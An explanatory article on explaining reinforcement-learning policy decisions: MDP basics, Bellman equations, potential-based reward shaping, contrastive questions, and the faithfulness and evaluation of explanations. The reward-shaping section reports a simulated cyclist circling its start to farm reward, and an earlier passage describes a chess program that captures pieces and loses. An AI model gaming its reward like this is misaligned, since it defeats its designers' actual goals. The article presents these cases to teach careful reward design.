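# Explaining why a Markov decision process policy takes a given action

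## Decision processes, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions to earn reward when the outcome of each may be uncertain. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the process can be in. The model grew out of operations research and optimal control in the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and engineers still use it. It is also the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns from the rewards its actions bring. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, credit Richard Bellman with popularising the model's central equation in 1957 and Chris Watkins with the most influential work combining MDPs and reinforcement learning, in 1989.

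People who oversee such an agent often want to know why it took a particular action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether a human operator should entrust a nuclear fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions the operator cannot understand. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation, and nearly all of them depend on a few definitions.

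### States, actions and rewards

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward is a single number and may be negative. The transition probabilities specify how likely each new state is, given the previous state and the action. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards.

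"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is defined, so the state must include anything in the past that matters for the future. A single frame of a video game does not meet this requirement, because a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave their game-playing program the last four frames.

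In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but a search that starts with a low battery may run the battery flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The whole problem fits in a table with one row for each combination of state, action and next state, giving the probability of that transition and its reward.

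Most states contain more than a battery level. Beechey and colleagues write a state as a list of features, each of which is one component of what the agent observes, such as a vehicle's speed, a pixel, or whether a door is open. A reward is a single number, even when it combines several goals. A designer who wants a robot arm to work both quickly and smoothly might give it +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky movement, but the arm's controller receives only the total at each step. The designer also uses rewards to specify what the agent should achieve. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

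### Return and discounting

What an agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by how far ahead it lies:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, which has weight 1. A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.9 a reward on the third step has weight 0.81.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process has no end. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 when it is seventeen steps away. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next step's reward. One can also read the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a probability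 of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

The same formula also works for tasks that end, such as a game or a delivery, if we treat the ending as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero.

Because any step may involve chance, the same action can lead to different returns on different occasions. The choice of action therefore depends on the expected return, which is the average of all possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

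### Policies and their values

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a probabilistic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so even a small problem with three actions and twenty states has about 3.5 billion of them (Vidyasagar, 2023, *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*).

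Three quantities serve to compare policies and actions:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy throughout.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a once, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the gain or loss from taking that action now instead of simply following the policy.

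These values all depend on the policy, and the same state can have very different values under different policies. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Any move from one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to a square at the bottom edge, while bumping into an edge gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves at random, the special square has a value of 8.8, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the agent is then likely to bump into the edge. Under the best possible policy, the same square has a value of 24.4, because the agent goes straight back to it and collects the 10 repeatedly.

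The advantage always averages to zero over the actions a policy takes. A positive advantage for an action therefore indicates that the policy could do better by taking that action more often.

### The Bellman optimality equation

An optimal policy has an expected return, from every state, at least as high as that of any other policy. Vidyasagar notes that every finite MDP can be proved to have an optimal policy, and that at least one is deterministic. Existence needs proof because the best policy from one starting state might do badly from another. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same state values and Q-values.

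Those optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in square brackets is the action's optimal Q-value, which is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The value of a state, V(s), is the Q-value of the best action available in it.

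There is one such equation for each state, and when γ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. In every state, the optimal policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, or either action if two tie. Sutton and Barto describe the Q-values as a cache of the results of looking ahead. An agent that has them can choose the best action without knowing anything about the states that will follow.

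### Tables and neural networks

When the states are few and the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can find the optimal values exactly or to any desired accuracy by filling in a table. The simplest method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, replaces the guess with the results, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the optimal ones. Policy iteration instead works on whole policies. It computes the values of the current policy, switches every state to the action that is best according to those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Each round of switches improves the policy, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure eventually stops at an optimal one.

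An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn the table of Q-values from experience. After each step, Watkins's Q-learning algorithm adjusts only the Q-value of the action just taken, moving it some way towards the reward received plus γ times the largest Q-value in the new state. Murphy gives the example of a line of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9, and a table that starts at zero. The reward affects entries one step further back on each run. The first time the agent reaches the end, the entry for the last step becomes 1. On the next run the entry for the step before it becomes 0.9, and on the run after that the first square's entry becomes 0.81. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges on the optimal Q-values.

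Tables are practical only for fairly small numbers of states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Tables also provide no way to generalize from one state to similar ones.

For large problems, a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, replaces the table. A value network estimates Q-values. The one in Mnih and colleagues' program takes in screen images and outputs one number for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number, apart from some random moves for exploration. A policy network outputs action probabilities directly, and its training commonly relies on a separate estimate of the state value. This arrangement is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.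 In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) built both into one network with two outputs that share all the earlier layers. Their training algorithm compares the return after an action with the critic's estimate for the state. The difference is an estimate of the advantage, and the algorithm makes the action more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) counts one actor-critic method, proximal policy optimisation, among the most used algorithms in the field. The critic helps with training, but the actor can act without it. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that developers of language models discard the critic once training ends, and that several recent systems never had one. Anyone trying to explain such a policy's actions may therefore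 have action probabilities but no Q-values.

### The junction example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand and illustrates several methods of explanation. A robot at a junction can go Right, go Left or Wait. Each action has a deterministic outcome, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The floor to the right of the junction is wet, and a parcel lies beyond it. Going Right gives a reward of −2 on the first step, because of the wet floor, 0 on the second, and 10 on the third, when the robot reaches the parcel and the episode ends. Once the robot has gone right, it can only continue. A charger is to the left, and going Left gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the episode. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the robot at the junction with the same choice one step later. The robot observes three true-or-false features at the junction: parcel present, floor wet and charger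 present. All three are true in this example.

Value iteration starts from an estimate of zero for every state and solves the problem in a few sweeps. The table below shows the estimated value of each action at the junction in each sweep, computed from the previous sweep's values.

| Sweep | Right | Left | Wait | Value of the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
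| 3 | 6.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5 | 5.49 | 6.1 |

For two sweeps Left looks best, because the 10 for the parcel has not yet worked its way back to the junction. By the third sweep it has, and after the fourth nothing changes any more. The final row holds the optimal Q-values, which one can check directly:

- Right: −2 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.1
- Left: 5
- Wait: 0.9 × 6.1 = 5.49

The Q-value for Wait assumes that the robot acts optimally from the next step on, so it goes Right then. If the robot's policy were to wait forever, Wait would have a value of 0. The optimal value of the junction is the largest of the three Q-values, 6.1, so the advantages are 0 for Right, −0.61 for Wait and −1.1 for Left. Right is therefore the only optimal action, though these numbers do not yet explain the choice.

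## Why an optimal action is hard to explain

At the junction the robot goes Right because 6.1 is more than 5.49 or 5. The same sentence, with different numbers, would explain any optimal action in any MDP. Bertram and Wei (2018) grant in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs* that an MDP is explainable in this general sense, since the optimal policy takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They write that, beyond this, why the solution "chooses a specific action at a specific time is opaque".

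They make the remark in passing, on the way to an algorithm that traces actions to rewards. The reasoning behind it runs roughly like this:

1. An optimal policy takes the action with the largest Q-value.
2. That Q-value is an average over all the futures the action could lead to, given what the policy will do later.
3. So the reasons for the action lie in states the agent has not visited yet.
4. The Q-value is a single number, which no longer contains the separate rewards and states that produced it.
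5. A person cannot list the futures and redo the sum.

If all this is right, someone who learns that an action has the largest Q-value has not learned why it is the best one.

### How far each step holds

The first two steps follow from the Bellman equation. The dependence on later choices complicates the explanation, because understanding the value of Wait at the junction also requires considering Right.

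The reason for an optimal action depends more on future rewards in some problems than in others. At the junction, Right is optimal only because of the parcel on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, Right would be worth 4.4 and Left would be the best action. The only reason for going Left would be a reward of 5 on the next step, which most people would find easy to understand.

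Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) write in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that the Q-value "acts as a bottleneck on the information exposed", because it measures how good an action is without recording how or why. A Q-value of 6.1 could come from a reward of −2 now and 8.1 (after discounting) later, or from 6.1 now and nothing afterwards. The Q-value alone can't distinguish these cases, but someone who also has the transition probabilities and the rewards can follow the policy forward from the junction and find the wet floor and the parcel.

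A person can do that in practice at the junction. In larger problems there is what *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) calls an inferential capability gap, meaning that the system and the person need different amounts of time to establish the same fact about the same model. In the paper's example, a robotic chef refuses to bake a cake because its planner has searched a large space of movements, slips and cooking steps and found no plan that works. Giving the user the whole search would hardly help, but the user can see at once that the robot cannot make the batter because it has no whisk. The last step of the argument therefore counts against handing over the entire calculation as an explanation, but not against giving a shorter one.

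### Is the value table already an explanation?

One could object that a solved MDP needs no further explanation. Anyone with the states, transitions, rewards and Q-values can check whether the Bellman equation holds in every state. If it does, they have a proof that each action in the policy is optimal, and it is unclear what else they would need.

Chess endings are a good test of this objection because computers have solved many of them. If the defender's replies are fixed, such an ending is a deterministic MDP. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. The title gives the number of positions with White to move, and the database contains the result of every one. In the longest win, White needs 262 moves to give mate. If the black king starts one square to the side, on a1 instead of b1, the win takes 121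 moves, and if it starts on a2, b2 or c1, the game is a draw. The article calls it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the point of the winning moves. ChessBase also reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, found two positions from the solution, twelve moves apart, equally obscure, and burst into laughter when he had to judge which came earlier.

Kasparov could have looked up the correct answer for either position, but he had no way to pick out the few facts about it that mattered. A complete table is not selective, in the sense that it doesn't mark any entry as more important than another.

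It is not contrastive either. A contrastive question asks "why this action rather than that one?", and Sreedharan and colleagues cite evidence from the social sciences that most everyday explanations answer such questions. The table shows that Right beats Left by 1.1, but they count a comparison of Q-values as only an abstract sort of proof, since it doesn't explain why either action has its value. At the junction, a better answer would be that the parcel is worth more than the charger, even after subtracting the penalty for the wet floor. The objection is right that the table contains everything needed to work that out, but the reader still has to find the relevant part.

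### Solutions and networks

Another objection is that an agent's actions are hard to explain only because the agent uses a neural network. On this view, people cannot read millions of parameters, and an agent without a network would not have this problem.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, worked on problems that could be solved exactly, without a neural network. One of their programs advised computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which two electives to take next. Students had to pass six electives in three terms, from at least three areas, and the transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Although the policy looked only three steps ahead and the rewards depended on just two degree requirements, the problem had 117.4 million states. Students who saw the recommendations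 kept asking why one choice was better than another, especially when they had preferred the other.

Khan and colleagues give two reasons why advice from an MDP policy is hard to follow. People have little intuition for the probability of an event several steps ahead, and the rewards usually express a preference among states rather than something tangible like money or time. Earlier expert systems printed the rules they had applied, in order, as an explanation, but Khan and colleagues rule that out for MDPs because the computation is too complex to present directly. Their system filled in sentence templates with how often an action leads to rewarded situations.

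A person may not understand why an action is best, given the rewards and what is likely to follow, or may not understand how a network's trained weights turn an observation into an action. The chess database presents only the first problem, since its solution is opaque but it has no network. A large network trained on the junction example would present only the second, since anyone can see why Right is best there but the weights would be unreadable. Yau and colleagues explicitly choose to address the first problem. They leave aside the agent's internal computations and look for the future states that make one action preferable to another.

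Networks that behave identically can differ in how strongly each state feature affects their output. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi, varying only the random seed. Using a model checker, a program that works through every state the taxi can reach, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs. For each of these 82, they ranked the state features by how strongly small changes in each one affected the output. The rankings differed moderately. Every ranking they list has the same feature in first place, but some networks had fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while others reversed the two. The differences inside the networks mattered when the researchers took five of them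 and raised the number of jobs from five to seven. One still always finished, one finished with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never did.

Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are underdetermined, because the same behaviour can have different, equally valid explanations. That seems too strong for a question about one network, whose weights either do or do not depend heavily on fuel, but the caution is reasonable for anyone who sees only the behaviour. All 82 taxis drive the same routes for the same passengers, so one explanation of the solution fits them all and would not show which of them fails at seven jobs.

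Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from predictions of its outcome, and a feature can influence a prediction without influencing the behaviour. In an actor-critic agent, the features that influenced the critic's estimate may therefore have had no influence on the actor's action.

### Ties

Even someone who fully understands the solution may not be able to tell which action the policy takes. Suppose the charger at the junction gave a reward of 6.1 instead of 5. Left and Right would have equal value, so both would be optimal. Bertram and Wei note that the choice then depends on the code that extracts the policy from the values. Some implementations take the lowest-numbered action and others pick at random. If the code takes the lowest-numbered action and Right comes before Left, the robot goes Right. The parcel explains why Right is as good as Left, but the robot goes Right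 rather than Left because of the numbering.

Yau and colleagues use an example with a tie to argue that one cannot, in general, recover the expected future from a trained agent's Q-values and has to record it during training. Their agent moves to one of two branches, and on each branch it can then collect either 2 or 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from the value of the starting state which branch the agent expects to take. The proof assumes that a person has only the values. Someone who also had the transition probabilities and the tie-breaking rule could run the policy forward and see where it goes.

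### Different rewards, same policy

The rewards can also vary without changing what the agent does. The classic result comes from work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach the learner to do something else. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward again on each lap.

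Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never causes such trouble. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 where the episode ends. For every move from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential then earns a bonus, and moving back costs it again, so going round in circles gains nothing.

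Klassen's slides give the proof. Take the Bellman equation for the original optimal Q-values and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. One can write the result as

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

where E is the average over possible next states. The two terms in γΦ(s′) cancel, so the equation is still true. It is also exactly the Bellman equation for a problem with rewards R + F, with Q − Φ in the place of Q. When γ is below 1 that equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values under the new rewards must be Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best.

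The junction example shows how much this leaves undetermined. The robot passes through two more states on the way to the parcel, one on the wet floor with an optimal value of 9 and one just before the parcel with an optimal value of 10. The table compares the original rewards with two shaped versions. Both versions use these optimal values as the two states' potentials, but version A gives the junction a potential of 0 and version B gives it 6.1.

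| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: Right, first step (wet floor) | −2 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Reward: second step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: third step (parcel) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: Left (charger) | 5 | 5 | −1.1 |
| Reward: Wait | 0 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Q-value of Right | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Q-value of Left | 5 | 5 | −1.1 |
| Q-value of Wait | 5.49 | 5.49 | −0.61 |

In version A the robot earns its whole return by stepping onto the wet floor, and the parcel is worth nothing, but the Q-values at the junction are unchanged. In version B the route to the parcel earns nothing, and the robot goes Right because the other two actions carry penalties. This version uses a potential equal to the optimal value, which, as Klassen points out, makes the optimal value of every state zero. The robot takes the same route in all three problems, but an accurate explanation that names rewards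 would cite the parcel in the original, the first step in version A and the penalties in version B.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a potential-based reward is the only change that is safe whatever the transition probabilities are. For a single known environment, many more changes are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition, which is that each state can be assigned a value that the originally optimal actions attain under the new rewards and all other actions fall short of. At the junction, any reward above about 8.64 for the parcel meets this condition, so rewards of 10 and 100 produce the same behaviour.

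An observer can learn more about the rewards from an agent that sometimes takes worse actions. Suppose the robot chose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage. It would go Right 53% of the time, Wait 29% and go Left 18%, and an observer could use these frequencies to calculate the gaps of 0.61 and 1.1 between the Q-values. Those gaps would rule out the parcel being worth 100. The observer still couldn't distinguish the original rewards from versions A and B, which have the same gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping can never be detected in this way.

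Economists and computer scientists meet this problem when they try to infer rewards from recorded choices, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that choices show which actions look better than others in the same state, but not directly how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is the value of what comes later. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an extreme case for agents that also value some randomness in their choices. The logarithm of such an agent's own action probabilities is a reward that reproduces its policy. Under that reward, every state has a value of zero, so future value doesn't affect the choice, and the only reason given for each action is that the agent tends to take it.

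Extra assumptions can determine which rewards an agent is acting on. Kang explains that econometricians fix in advance the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Skalse and colleagues suggest that observing the same agent in several environments would narrow the possible rewards. A designer who wrote the rewards can look them up. But if they include shaping rewards, added to guide the agent toward a goal, an explanation may cite those and leave out the goal.

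### Size, chance and approximation

These difficulties arise even in small problems without randomness, but size and chance make explanation harder. Bertram and Wei note that the number of table entries grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Thirty true-or-false features give about a billion states.

Chance increases the number of possible futures and weakens the link between a good action and a good result. Suppose the robot slips on the wet floor one time in ten, which ends the episode there with a return of −2. Right is then worth 0.9 × 6.1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.29, which is still more than 5 for Left, so Right remains optimal. But each run that goes Right returns either 6.1 or −2, and someone who watches a bad run may well decide that going Right was a mistake. Explaining the action requires describing a range of possible outcomes, most of which will not happen in any given run.

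Approximation causes a different problem, because "it has the highest expected return" may then be false. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. Running its policy forward would show what happens when it plays, but it stopped because of what it wrongly expected to happen. The futures behind a learned agent's value estimates can therefore differ from those its actions bring about, and a person who asks "why this action?" may want either explained.

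## What an explanation of an action should answer, and how to judge it

Someone who asks why the robot at the junction went Right could have any of these questions in mind:

- Which features of the state led to the action? The robot observed a parcel.
- Why did it go Right rather than Left? The parcel outweighs both the wet floor and the charger.
- What is the action for? It gets the robot to the parcel.
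- What would have changed it? Without the parcel, the robot would have gone Left.

The parcel belongs in every answer here, but the wet floor belongs only in the comparison with Left, because it counts against going Right. It is not part of the action's purpose, and the robot would still go Right if the floor were dry.

Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes why-questions in general as contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, although people often leave the alternative unsaid. The answer depends on the alternative. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a barn that caught fire. The barn contained oxygen, but so did the nearby buildings that didn't burn. A lit cigarette in the hay would explain the difference. At the junction, the value of the charger helps explain why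 the robot did not go Left, but it is irrelevant to why the robot did not wait. Waiting is worse only because it delays the trip to the parcel.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a study in which 89.9% of the questions people asked about a computer's plans were contrastive why-questions. The most common kind was about an action in the plan, and a significant proportion also named the action the person had expected instead. When people don't name an alternative, a method that compares two actions has to guess it, and their expectations are a reasonable guide. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), people watched programs play a strategy game, and about half of their "why" and "why didn't" questions came from seeing something unexpected or not seeing something they had expected.

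Questions about purpose are harder to answer for a policy than for a person. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) cites the psychologist Malle's finding that about three in four explanations of actions give a reason, meaning what the agent intends and how the action helps. An MDP policy contains no stated intention, so an explanation method has to infer one from the rewards or states that the policy is likely to reach.

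### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things one could explain about an agent: its behaviour, or how it acts; the outcomes of its actions, such as the expected return; and predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes made by the agent or an outside observer.

They illustrate the difference with a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and says the destination is 10 miles away. The sign at the second points left and says 2 miles. Each turn has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination has a reward of 10. Without discounting, the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. One version of the vehicle uses only the arrow, and would pick a direction at random if it could not see one.

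At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. Hiding the arrow would lower the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5, but the return would still be 8. The arrow therefore explains the turn without affecting the distance travelled. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip. Hiding the arrow there would lower the expected return from 9 to 4, so the arrow affects both the behaviour and the outcome.

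This vehicle never uses the distance on the sign, but an observer can use it to predict the return. An observer who knows only that the vehicle is at one of the two junctions would estimate 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Reading "10 miles" would lower the estimate to 8, and reading "2 miles" would raise it to 9. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the vehicle steers by distance. Beechey and colleagues warn of this mistake because several earlier studies scored features by their effect on a value estimate, and such scores explain the prediction of the return rather than the choice of action.

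### A single action or a pattern

Rachum and colleagues argue that a single action is often the wrong thing to explain. They imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Playing the song once isn't odd, but the operators want to know why it comes up so often.

To make such questions precise, Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy π, where a higher number means that the policy shows the pattern more strongly. (Beechey and colleagues also use "behaviour" for a single decision.) For instance, a measure of tailgating could be the average probability that a car does not slow down in situations where it is close to the vehicle ahead. "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is m(π) high?" This measure depends only on action probabilities, so one can compute it without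 running the agent. If the policy is a neural network, one can also calculate how each of the network's parameters affects the measure.

Contrastive questions fit the same scheme. "Why Right rather than Left?" becomes a question about

m(π) = π(Right | s) − π(Left | s)

where π(Right | s) is the probability of going Right in state s. A question about one action in one state is thus a special case. The argument for studying patterns is strongest when a policy chooses at random, since chance may be all there is to say about why one song came up and not another. The robot at the junction goes Right every time, so explaining the single action also explains the pattern in that state.

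The idea is still a proposal, because Rachum and colleagues have not built a method that explains such measures. They also acknowledge that the result depends on which situations the measure includes. A measure of overtaking that covers only cars 20 metres behind another vehicle would give a misleadingly low score to a policy that pulls out at 10 metres.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

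An explanation can address the right question and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper is about natural language processing, but the distinction applies equally to agents.

A "reasoning process" is difficult to check directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more exact definition, in which attribution scores are faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions (changes to the input, such as hiding part of it) and a tolerance. There are two conditions:

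- The scores predict how each intervention changes the output, to within the tolerance.
- The interventions are of a kind that the model's training covered.

Without the condition about training, a test might show only how the model reacts to inputs it never normally receives. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg also favour treating it that way, arguing that an explanation is an approximation and always loses some information.

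For an agent, we also have to specify what the explanation should be faithful to. An explanation of behaviour should match the policy, an explanation of a prediction should match the value estimates, and an explanation of an outcome should match what happens when the policy acts in the true environment. For example, Yau and colleagues' badly trained blackjack agent overestimated its chance of going bust. Saying that it stopped because another card was too risky would be faithful to its value estimates but false about the game.

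An explanation's plausibility does not show whether it is accurate. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that systems trained on human-written explanations may explain an agent's actions in ways that are plausible but invalid, which may lead people to trust the agent without good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

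Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation helps people do a task. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses the related term "actionability" for an explanation's ability to change what people do. A misleading explanation can also change what people do, so a test of usefulness needs a task that people can do well or badly.

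Beechey and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but useless. Their agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is 0 in every state. In one position, the agent has to take the bottom-centre square or lose. They scored each of the nine squares by its contribution to the predicted return, and every score was zero. These scores are correct, because no square can help predict a return that never varies, but they don't help explain the agent's move. When they scored contributions to the outcome instead, the opponent's two squares scored highest, which reflects the need to block.

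Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented example to show that an explanation can be useful but unfaithful. Their imaginary system explains a model's output by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A real system could do this only if it could detect when the model was wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's performance.

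### How researchers measure them

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test an explanation's faithfulness by intervention, removing the features or states it marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. Removing the others should make little difference. At the junction, removing the parcel switches the optimal action from Right to Left, while removing the charger leaves it unchanged, so an explanation of the action that ranks the charger above the parcel would fail. A test must be able to produce such failures because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, a check that could never refute an explanation cannot support it either.

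Different tests can give different results. Drying the floor raises the Q-value of Right from 6.1 to 8.1 but doesn't change the action, so the wet floor matters in a test based on Q-values but not in one based on actions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses measures of faithfulness that rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Different explanations can also score equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes, and tested how often altering the location each method scored highest changed the network's decision. The methods highlighted different features, but their average rates were within 0.02 of one another. Such tests are therefore better at ruling out bad explanations than at identifying the best one.

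Another approach is to test a method on a system whose workings are already known. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes using an Atari games console, because nobody can confirm that a heat map shows a deep network's true reason when that reason is unknown. It also criticizes methods that train a simple model to imitate a network and then report how often the two agree, since this only compares the simple model with another black box. Gross and colleagues' 82 taxi networks, which drove identically but ranked their features differently, are a reason to take that criticism seriously. A solved MDP like the junction example gives the ground truth for the environment and the optimal values, but not for the weights of a network trained on it.

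Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring an explanation's usefulness through tasks with observable results, such as predicting the agent's next action, picking its goal from a list, or identifying a change to the state that would make it act differently. In their example, an agent controls a soldier in a small grid world with farmers and skeletons. After seeing explanations, people must decide whether the agent's goal is to protect the villager, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. But the next action may be easy to guess without any explanation, and a task is pointless if the explanation contains the answer. For instance, a counterfactual explanation usually reveals a change that would alter the action.

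Ratings are easier to collect. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing. Gyevnar and Towers object that ratings measure people's opinions and are not sufficient on their own. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) supports this objection with a study that compared actionable explanations, placebo explanations and no explanations. The average error per choice in the test was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with none, but the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice session.

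Most methods have no evidence of either kind. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that only 55 of 238 works in the field included a user study.

### Methods by the question they answer

Saulières divides methods that explain single actions into two groups. Feature importance methods (54 works) explain an action by the parts of the current state that led to it. Expected outcome methods (31 works) explain it by what is likely to follow. The table sorts the main families into these groups and lists the question each family answers and what its explanations should be faithful to. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among the features.

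| Family | Question it answers | Should be faithful to | Saulières's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Which parts of the observation affected the output? | The policy or the value estimates, depending on the output tested | Feature importance |
| Shapley values | How much did each state feature contribute? | The policy for behaviour, the value estimates for predictions, the policy and environment for outcomes | Feature importance |
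| Counterfactual states | What change to the state would have changed the action? | The policy | Feature importance |
| Counterfactual actions | What would have followed from a different action? | The environment and the policy afterwards | Expected outcomes |
| Reward decomposition | Which kinds of reward make this action better than that one? | The value estimates | Expected outcomes |
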